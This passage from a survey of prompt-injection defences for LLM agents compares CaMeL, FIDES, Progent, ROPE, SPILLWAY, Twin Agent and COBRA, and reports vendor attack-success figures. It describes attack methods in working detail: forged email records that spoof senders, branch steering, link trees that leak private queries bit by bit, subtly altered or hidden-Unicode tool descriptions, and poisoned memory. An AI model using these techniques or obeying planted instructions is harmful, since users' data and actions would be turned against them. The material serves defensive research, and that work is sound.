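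The FIDES planner can open a hidden variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy may block any important action that follows. The planner can also query a reader model about the variable without opening it. A policy can apply different rules to different parts of a call. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message, so that a user can safely send a colleague a summary of a stranger's email. With the meeting notes, this rule would have the same result as CaMeL's strict one. It would block the address because it came from the notes, even if it was genuine.

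Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary planner without rules carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES with its rules carried out none. But AgentDojo's attackers try to get the agent to do something extra, and the rules in this test did not check the arguments of tool calls. The result is therefore little evidence of whether FIDES would stop an attacker from substituting an address.

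Without attacks, the undefended agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four environments. An ordinary planner under FIDES-style rules completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. A company deciding whether to protect its agent would care more about the fall from 84% to 50% than about the gain over the ordinary planner under rules, which the paper's introduction highlights. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the rules worked as intended.

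### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between an existing agent and its tools, without changing the agent or trying to hide untrusted text from it. A list of rules sets which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and the check blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing these rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model write them:

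1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model writes a first policy from the user's request.
2. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It doesn't see the call's result at this point.
3. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, compares the old and new policies.

The comparison is the most distinctive part of Progent. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

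A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update can remove permissions without approval but needs approval to add them. A company can have a person review requests for new permissions, or have software accept or refuse them all.

This guarantee might not protect the user in the meeting notes example. The user's request doesn't contain the address, so the first policy might allow email to anyone. After reading the hostile notes, the model might restrict email to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this change without approval because the change only removes permissions, and the report would go to the attacker.

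If the first policy doesn't allow email, allowing the agent to write to that address expands the policy, and a person can refuse the expansion. The decision depends on whether that person recognises the address, as it did with CaMeL. If the policy limits attachments to the report, the instruction to forward the inbox should fail in either case, but a policy that permits any email to anyone might allow it.

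Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent stayed about as useful. In this test, software approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

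*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policy. This criticism is fair for the careless-user setting but weaker when a person reviews policy expansions, although the meeting notes show that an update can be harmful without expanding the policy.

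### Progent against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can be weak even when fixed attacks almost never succeed against it, so Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. Their attack presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step to try to get the policy model to allow it.

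AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. Progent also withstood the adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one isn't a very demanding test. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey.

The study also used only eight user tasks from each of three environments, and in one environment no attack worked even without a defence. The researchers didn't try an automatically optimised attack, or one that used only actions the policy already allowed. With the defence, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

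Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) later tested Progent against stronger attacks in *SPILLWAY*, replaying injections that a program had optimised against it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success rose from 2.9% with the standard attack to 12.1% on travel tasks, and from 7.6% to 12.4% on team-chat tasks. Even these adapted attacks succeeded far less often than attacks did against most of the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, although the studies used different models and attacks.

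### When a document has to choose the next step

All these systems work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do, but sometimes it can't. A user might ask an agent to fix a printer by following the manufacturer's repair guide, or to install a program according to its setup file. The guide may call for a test and then for different repairs depending on the result. CaMeL's planner can't list those steps without reading the guide. It could write a program that repeatedly asks the reader for the next step and carries it out, but then the author of the guide would control the agent despite the separation.

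Tasks like these are common in some kinds of work. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on retrieved data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and over 40% of its banking and team-chat tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, so FIDES blocks the payment the user wanted.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, sort requests by how much the user leaves open:

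- **Fully specified.** The user names the action and all its details.
- **Parameter-open.** The user names the action, but the agent has to look up a detail. The meeting-notes request belongs here.
- **Action-open.** The user leaves the action itself to a document. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about updating a code repository.

The AgentDyn benchmark tests several defences on tasks that require agents to revise their plans as they work. CaMeL completed none of the tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7%, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, so its good results on AgentDojo don't carry over to less predictable work.

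Some researchers accept this limit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper discussed by Willison (2025), recommends designs for agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". That is reasonable for an agent with one narrow job, but many people want a general assistant.

FIDES offers a partial solution by limiting how much information from untrusted text can reach the planner. When a user wants a meeting added to the calendar only if an email requests one, the planner has the reader model check the email, and software restricts the reader's output to "yes" or "no". This single bit can't contain an injected instruction, so the policy may let the planner act on it. The planner could also have the reader choose from a short list of permitted actions.

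This works for the calendar, but a useful list for the repair guide might have to include most of what the agent can do. Costa and colleagues also left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't show how well restricting answers works.

### Short hints in Twin Agent

Several systems from 2026 try to recover these tasks by letting a little more information through. Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, uses two agents: an Explore Agent, which reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent, which acts but can't read untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters. A separate detector blocks hints that look like injections.

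They tested this on 232 software bugs, treating the users' bug reports as untrusted and planting attacks in them. When the two agents couldn't communicate, the acting agent fixed none of the bugs because it couldn't find out what was wrong. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed 62.5%, about as many as an undefended agent. None of the planted attacks succeeded, compared with 97% without a defence.

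The design relies on strong models being hard to mislead in so few words. To test this, Hu and colleagues optimised malicious hints and added text to the bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy out the hints. In a separate test, it copied them every time. In the full test, the detector missed malicious hints in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all cases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. It also costs about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

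Short hints suit debugging better than the meeting notes, because an attacker's email address fits easily into 100 characters and a hint containing it would look just like a useful one. The test also treated the code repository as trusted, so the Safe Agent could read any setup file in it. This would be risky if the project came from a stranger.

### Checking who supplied a value

ROPE lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps, but it restricts where the sensitive arguments in the agent's calls can come from. Before the agent retrieves anything, a model called the router reads the user's request and sets a rule for each of these arguments. A payment's recipient, for instance, might have to appear in the request itself, in a message from a person the user named, or in the user's own protected records. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software looks for the value in those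 sources. It matches whole values, so a trusted mention of notevil.com doesn't authorise evil.com.

ROPE would refuse both addresses in the shared meeting notes, because anyone might have written them. If the user had asked for the address in Alice's email, ROPE could accept it. An attacker can claim to be Alice in an email, but the mail system would show that it came from a different account. The same check makes some action-open tasks possible. ROPE completed the task with John's email because the details came from his authenticated message.

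On AgentDyn's parameter-open tasks, agents with ROPE completed 44.2%, compared with 24.2% for the best competing defence that kept attacks rare. Action-open tasks remained hard for agents with any of the defences and for undefended agents. None of the four models completed three of the eight tasks.

ROPE's guarantee covers the source of a value but not the agent's reason for using it. Ma and colleagues point out that an injection could still steer the agent towards the wrong choice among acceptable values. ROPE also rejects correct values that the agent worked out itself if they don't appear in an accepted source.

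SPILLWAY is designed to recover requests like the meeting-notes example from Lim and colleagues. It first removes text that looks like an instruction to the agent, then checks each proposed destination against the user's request and against structured fields in tool results, such as an email's sender. An address that appears only in the body of the notes fails this check. A language model then judges whether the user's request implies that recipient, and whether the user asked for this action and content. If both are true, the agent sends the report.

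The judge never considers an address that was inside the removed text, which would stop a note that told the agent to send everything to a stranger. But the attacker in the meeting-notes example changed only the address in the sentence, so there may be nothing for SPILLWAY to remove, and the judge has no evidence that the address is false. Lim and colleagues' own analysis allows for an attacker's address getting through this way.

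The table gives results against standard attacks with fixed wording. It doesn't rank the systems, because AgentDojo and AgentDyn differ in difficulty and the models differ too.

| System | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% → 36.7% | 49.6% → 0.3% |
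| SPILLWAY | AgentDojo, average of three small models | 54.0% → 52.2% | 30.5% → 0% |

These systems combine safety and usefulness much better than earlier ones did, but each team tested its own design. When Lim and colleagues reran ROPE, they found successful attacks in three of seven environments, at rates from 1.0% to 4.8%. SPILLWAY's filter includes a rule for the exact markers that surround AgentDojo's standard injections, which probably helps its agent stay on task in that benchmark. The filter doesn't explain the zero attack success rate, at least for the one model tested with the destination check but without the filter. Injections from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, though not against SPILLWAY itself, succeeded 0.6% of the time.

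### Agents that instruct other agents

Separation inside one agent can fail when that agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

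The database agent and the coordinator both kept the hidden instruction away from their planners. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore trusted the attacker's instruction and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

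The remedy, multi-CaMeL, connects agents through two channels. One carries the parent agent's instructions, and the other carries values with their labels, which the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited this weakness, so the purpose-built attack is better evidence of the danger. The researchers didn't set any policies on arguments, so their results don't test the substituted address either.

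### Rebuilding an agent or adding a check

Of these systems, CaMeL is the closest to CCIS. Its plan reaches the interpreter by a route that untrusted text can't enter, and a document can't add steps to it, just as a caller's tones couldn't control a trunk converted to CCIS. FIDES's yes-or-no answers resemble CCIS's continuity tone, which could show whether the voice path worked but couldn't direct a call.

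The comparison with telephony fails for addresses, because a telephone exchange never had to take a number from the conversation. Suppose Bell had offered to connect callers to any number that the person on the other end read out. Separate signalling would have kept that person from seizing a trunk, but not from reading out a number that was expensive to call. Agents routinely take values such as addresses from the content they read, so they need rules about those values as well as a separate route for instructions.

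CaMeL also resembles CCIS in how much it replaces. Narisetty and colleagues classify CaMeL as a rewrite of the agent, and FIDES requires developers to adopt its planner. Progent is much easier to add. Developers can build it in with a few lines of code, and users can protect a finished product by routing its connections to the model and tools through a Progent server. The server can't check tools built into the product, because calls to those tools never pass through it.

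Systems that are easy to add usually have less information about where an argument came from. A check at the tool boundary can inspect the address in a proposed email, but not how the model arrived at it. Narisetty and colleagues left open whether an added check could track provenance without access to the model's internals. ROPE and SPILLWAY partly solve this by searching trusted sources for the finished value instead of tracing it through the model. For both, someone still has to go through the tools and identify which arguments and fields matter.

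A company can adopt any of these systems for a single agent without waiting for anyone else, whereas CCIS had to be installed at both ends of a trunk. That advantage disappears when agents from different companies work together, because multi-CaMeL's labels are useful only if the receiving agent respects them.

CaMeL prevents instructions in a document from adding steps to the agent's task, so it meets the first condition for retiring a channel in that respect. Whether it also meets the condition for details such as addresses depends on the policy. Progent still lets instructions in documents reach the model, so its protection depends entirely on how narrowly its rules fit the task.

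## What attackers can still do when instructions are kept separate

If an agent's software works as CaMeL is meant to, a stranger's text can't add a step to the agent's plan. An attacker can still replace the address in the meeting notes, because a correct plan can act on false information. Attackers can also learn secrets from the steps an agent takes, or mislead the person who reads its answer. The plan itself depends on material that the agent trusts with little checking, such as tool descriptions and stored memories.

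### False data in a correct plan

A mail tool returns each email as a record with named fields. The mail system fills in the sender field, so an agent can reasonably rely on it, but the body can contain anything. Quotation marks and braces show where each field begins and ends.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the body of an email imitates a second record with a false sender. The mail tool marks the attacker's punctuation as ordinary text, so conventional software would read the record correctly. A model, however, often treats the imitation as a separate email from the person it names. The model then continues the user's task using the attacker's information, even though it has not followed any injected instruction.

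SQL injection needs the exact character that the parser expects, but this attack can succeed with a rough imitation. In tests on GPT-5.2 where the real records used straight quotation marks, imitations worked 43% of the time with curly quotes and 39% with dollar signs. Across six models from 2025, the standard attack succeeded in 31–43% of tests with records like these, and in 33–100% of tests with simplified web pages, where the attacker imitated a button.

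Choi and colleagues then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against agents based on GPT-5.2. The benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence, but the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. Training a model to ignore injected instructions evidently doesn't teach it which data to trust.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
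|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomised field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Randomising field names is the simplest of these defences. The software adds an unpredictable suffix to names such as "sender", so a forged record has the wrong names. This can fail when an agent processes a whole list, for example to add up payments, because the agent may include a fake entry regardless of its field names.

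Separating the planner from the reader stopped only some attacks. With CaMeL's policies turned off, 25.0% of the attacks still succeeded because the reader extracted false values and the planner's program used them. Strict mode stopped every attack by tracking where values came from, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

### Steering a plan between its branches

The planner for an agent that operates websites through a screen has to write branches for many possibilities, because the contents of each page aren't available in advance. A plan might have the agent approve a loan if the page shows that the applicant's documents are complete. An attacker who controls part of the page can make that condition look true.

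*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It found that plans for such agents need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo, so an attacker has many more places to interfere.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to drug doses, across nine fields. A separate planner gave almost no protection against the attacks that suited ordinary agents. An agent with one failed 89.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a standard agent.

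Their remedy, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may use and what values it may send, and it sets these limits before the agent sees any page. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the planner-based agent's performance on tasks without attacks. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force. It doesn't count attacks that steer the agent to a bad choice within those limits, so the result doesn't show that the limits were tight enough to protect the user.

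### What an agent's actions reveal

Even when software stops an agent from sending a secret, an observer may be able to infer it from what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other used an error that an attacker could trigger.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains how labels can miss such a leak. In a simplified version of its example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL adds a secret label only when the program changes the variable, so if the balance is high, the variable stays public even though it now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can email a stranger if the variable is still "rich", and the policy will allow it.

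They also found a leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that retries failed attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer about the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. But a stranger can't write the planner's program, so these leaks require a plan that already has a suitable form. It is unclear how often real plans do.

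Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every step carries labels forward, and gave computer-checked proofs of its security properties. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, but turning those policies on halved CaMeL's score. The proofs don't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

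Web browsing gives attackers an easier way to watch an agent's choices. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe an attack that works like this:

1. The attacker adds a link to a page that the agent is likely to visit.
2. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers further links on different topics.
3. The agent follows the one most relevant to the user's private question.
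4. The site offers a narrower set of topics, and the process repeats.

An agent's choice among k links reveals up to log₂ k bits, or up to two bits when there are four links. On 500 questions from the StackExchange websites, the attack needed an average of 6.5 rounds per question and recovered the concepts in the questions with an F1 score of 0.89. A score of 1 would mean that it found every concept and made no wrong guesses. Four defences, including FIDES and Spotlighting, changed the score by less than 0.03. A check on outgoing text finds nothing because the agent never sends the question itself.

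Liang and colleagues reduced the score to 0.39 by having the agent download a selection of pages that didn't depend on the user's question, then choose among the local copies. This hides most of the choice from the attacker's site, though the score shows some information still gets out.

### Harm done in text alone

An agent that summarises a document may take no action that a reference monitor would check. If the document's author gets the agent to write a slanted summary, the user is harmed by believing it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly left this problem out of their goals. Lim and colleagues say that no check on an action's destination can stop injected text from appearing in an answer or in a message to a legitimate recipient.

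Data injection can make such an answer more persuasive. Choi and colleagues connected ChatGPT and Claude to email and got them to name the wrong sender for a message. In a workplace chat, Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's words to the channel administrator. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack works.

Software could show users which sources an answer relied on, and this might have exposed the false senders. It would help less with a slanted report from a known source, because a provenance label records where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Blocking every answer based on untrusted text isn't practical, since the agent then couldn't summarise a stranger's email.

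### Labels that are wrong from the start

Labelling systems generally treat everything the user enters as trusted. If the user pastes in a stranger's email, the software gives the email the user's authority, and in CaMeL the planner reads it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps in CaMeL's security. A separate box for pasted material would let the software label that material correctly, but only if people used the box.

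Developers can also forget to label a source. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES trusts unlabelled data, and the language designed by Garby and colleagues has the same default. With this default, a forgotten label may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, because the mistake would then tend to block something the user wanted, and someone would probably notice.

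In tests by Choi and colleagues, 23.1% of data injections succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode, hardly fewer than with no policies at all, because a bug dropped the labels when the reader extracted a value. Strict mode's low completion rate suggests that cautious labelling can reduce the number of tasks completed, but strict mode also tracks indirect influences between values, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a safer default.

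### Tool descriptions from outsiders

Many agents connect to other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool's supplier also describes what the tool does and how to use it. The agent's software usually puts these descriptions in the system prompt. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat them as trusted information that a planner may use, so a hostile description reaches CaMeL's planner, which doesn't receive untrusted text.

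In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make small changes to tool descriptions until agents chose the attacker's tool and gave it a value the attacker wanted. An agent asked to read a project report might open a file of login keys instead. The attack succeeded 95.32% of the time on one benchmark, and filtering by five detectors didn't lower that figure. The altered descriptions averaged 70 tokens. An earlier method relied on much longer text, and its success rate fell from 81.2% to 31% under a length limit.

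*ETDI* (2025) proposes that suppliers sign each version of a description, so that an agent's software can reject forgeries and unapproved changes. COBRA similarly stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each description the user approves. In five test cases, this check stopped every altered description, while four got through without it. The test was very small, but comparing fingerprints is simple and should work reliably.

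Neither method shows that the approved description was honest. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes text that an approval screen doesn't display but the model still reads. A genuine supplier could sign a description containing such text, and the user would approve it without seeing the hidden text.

The tool's code can also be hostile. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a signed document-scanning tool that kept data from earlier jobs and hid it in later requests to a destination it was allowed to contact. A security program from Meta blocked direct transfers to unlisted destinations, but the hidden leak succeeded in all three trials under each of the program's seven configurations.

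Their alternative runs every job in temporary copies of the tool. Each copy holds only the data that its destination may see, so hidden code has nothing else to leak. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while data leaked in 5.9–74.5% of runs under the defences they compared it with. Their method doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty, but it doesn't stop a tool from sending harmful commands to a permitted destination.

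### Poisoned memory

Agents store facts and preferences for use in later sessions. An attacker's sentence can enter memory the same way, perhaps rewritten as a user preference. *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that an email archive can have a similar effect if the agent reads it repeatedly.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long one poisoned tool result could influence an agent. They added the attack once, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in fresh sessions, so only memory could carry the attack forward. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of related tasks. Depending on the memory system, the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15–46% of sequences. When a model refined the attack for each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

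The attack was less effective when memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. In those tests, which mixed different kinds of task, the agent carried out the attack on at most 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and never with the system called Letta. But with the most vulnerable system, 45% of sequences contained at least one successful attack.

The study shows why labels need to stay with stored text, though not that poisoned memory would defeat CaMeL, because these agents had no separate planner. If the software recorded that a memory came from a stranger's email, a policy could restrict its use, but memory systems often summarise and merge entries, which can obscure their source. Defences that remove poison as it enters memory are unreliable. *MemPoison* (2026) found that they became much weaker against less direct attacks, such as those that combine several entries or stay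 dormant until a particular situation arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that storing and retrieving more information makes memory more useful but gives attackers more opportunities.

### Policies written by a model

A reference monitor can enforce a bad policy perfectly. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote access rules in a single attempt. For policies that were supposed to deny something, 62.5% of the rules were wrong even though their syntax was valid, and some blocked nothing. When access was supposed to depend on who owned an item, 60% of the rules omitted that condition. These figures show that a model can write an unsafe policy without any attacker, though they don't describe the best available practice, because the single attempt was a baseline for the paper's more structured method.

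Progent's results against data injection are a milder example. Progent stopped attacks when its policy restricted the value the attacker had changed, but sometimes the policy didn't restrict that value.

Some systems also write new rules from experience, which attackers can try to influence. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an attacker could cause a genuinely harmful episode from which one such system learned a rule that was too broad. Such a rule would probably block legitimate work, so the attacker would disrupt the system more than control it. The paper found no reliable way to plant an instruction directly in the system's rules, push a useful rule out of use or fool the model that judged whether an episode was harmful.

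### Asking the user

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is safe, the agent can ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly.

Hyrax, a website that covered the announcement, describes a more useful test in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after more than 50 prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was promoting automatic review at the time, but the difference is large. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a stream of small ones.

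Automatic review does worse when the action looks right but the information behind it is false. Choi and colleagues tested a model that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of 108 data injections and sent the other 14 to a person, but gave the correct reason for only one of those 14.

People have the same difficulty. In another attack, the description of a proposed software change contained a fake record of harmless code, so the agent never looked at the malicious code it was about to accept. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all asked for confirmation, but their on-screen explanations repeated the false record, so a developer would have had to check the code separately to notice.

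*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do.

A misled agent can also keep asking. If a reviewer wrongly approves each harmful request with probability p, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one approval in n requests is

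1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests has a 92% chance of approving at least one out of 50. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that when the model made repeated requests and no reference monitor backed up the approval step, harmful actions got through in at least 92.6% of runs. It recommends refusing automatically after a fixed number of requests. The approval prompt should also show facts that the software has checked, such as the recipient's actual address and its source, because the model's explanation may be wrong.

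### Which of these attacks resemble those on SS7

Hostile tool descriptions, pasted text and poisoned memories exploit much the same weakness as forged SS7 messages. Each arrives through a channel the receiver trusts without reliably checking who wrote the material. Memory can be worse in one respect, because a stored "preference" may no longer have any record of its source, while an SS7 message carries a sender's address, even if it is false.

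Authentication wouldn't stop a signed tool that contains hidden code, just as it wouldn't stop attacks from leased SS7 addresses. Running a tool in temporary copies helps because it limits the data its code receives, even when the supplier is genuine.

False data resembles SS7 attacks less closely, although both can make a correct procedure produce a harmful result. If an SS7 attacker falsely reports that a phone has joined a new network, authentication could expose the lie, because only the phone's real new network should be able to send that report. An agent often has to read product reviews or emails to do its job, but anyone may write them, and confirming who wrote one doesn't show that it is true.

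A deceptive document can mislead an agent and, through the agent's slanted summary, the user. Telephone signalling had no counterpart to this, because a lying caller could mislead the person who answered but not the exchange.

Leaks through an agent's choices have no close counterpart in the SS7 attacks either. Someone tracking a phone over SS7 usually doesn't need to infer where it is from other behaviour, because an unprotected network will answer a location query directly.

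## How deployed agents handle untrusted text

CaMeL and the other systems that enforce separation outside the model come from research papers. Judging by their makers' descriptions, the best-known commercial agents still let one model read untrusted text and choose the next action. Developers train that model to resist injections, then add safeguards suited to the agent's job. A browser agent operates websites, often while the user is logged in. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, while an office agent searches email and company documents.

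### Safeguards in the products

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this attacker, a model that learned to find successful attacks through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing. OpenAI also uses the attacker to find weaknesses before releasing a model widely. OpenAI's newest models had already done so well on the usual tests that the company could no longer learn much from them.

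Confirmation prompts catch some of what training misses. OpenAI designed the agent in its Atlas browser to ask before consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless the task needs an account, and to avoid broad requests such as "take whatever action is needed" on an inbox. In Claude Code, a classifier now does most of the action review by default.

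TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary application code check every tool call against the user's own permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. The permission check is useful, but it wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration, because the user was allowed to send email.

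Sandboxes and restricted modes limit what an agent can do even if the model follows injected instructions. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a coding agent's commands can reach. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting for people at high risk of attack. It turns off some features and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so the model can't pass data to an attacker's website by visiting it. Liang and colleagues' remedy for leaks through browsing choices also used local copies.

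Google's Chrome browser comes closer to the designs that enforce separation outside the model. In December 2025 Google described a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each action the agent proposes with the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Another check limits which websites the agent may read from and which it may act on during a task.

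This is more like Progent than CaMeL, because the model that plans the agent's actions still reads the pages. The critic is also a language model, so it can misjudge an action in ways a fixed rule would not.

### One attempt, ten and a hundred

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. In Anthropic's 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

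Suppose that every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success and that attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success would then be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after a hundred attempts

The real figures were lower, and the gap at a hundred attempts was large, most likely because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If no attack could work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of succeeding, the overall rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Anthropic reported.

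Three numbers can't confirm this model. Attackers who kept trying similar wording would produce much the same pattern, and a scenario that withstood a hundred attempts might fail against a better attacker. But if the model is roughly right, the user is safer in a hard scenario than the 4.7% average suggests, while in a vulnerable one an attacker succeeds more than half the time within ten attempts and almost always within a hundred. An attacker who can send many emails should therefore care less about the average than about finding a vulnerable scenario.

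### The developers' figures

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* discusses the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the same month. Both models are now several releases old, but the results show how much the setting matters.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
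|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding tasks | 200 | None | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | All on | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Operating a screen | Unlimited | All on | 50% |

No attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but they usually succeeded when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying. Screen-operating agents must process whatever a website displays, whereas a coding task can be much more structured. The added safeguards reduced the attack success rate over 200 attempts by about a quarter, which is useful but far from enough to protect someone's bank account.

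The true success rate could also be above zero. If the 200 attempts were independent, a rate as high as 1.5% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a later figure from the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In coding tests with 200 adaptive attack attempts per scenario, the success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. If these rates are per attempt, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked would be higher.

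Anthropic also sells the model behind Fable 5 as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions on work in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside tester. In Anthropic's wider tests of attacks on agents, however, it was only about as resistant as two earlier models, so the improvement from one release to the next depends on the test.

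OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so about one in 35 got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections, but that figure is less useful for an agent that spends its time reading other people's text. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

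### A common test for current models

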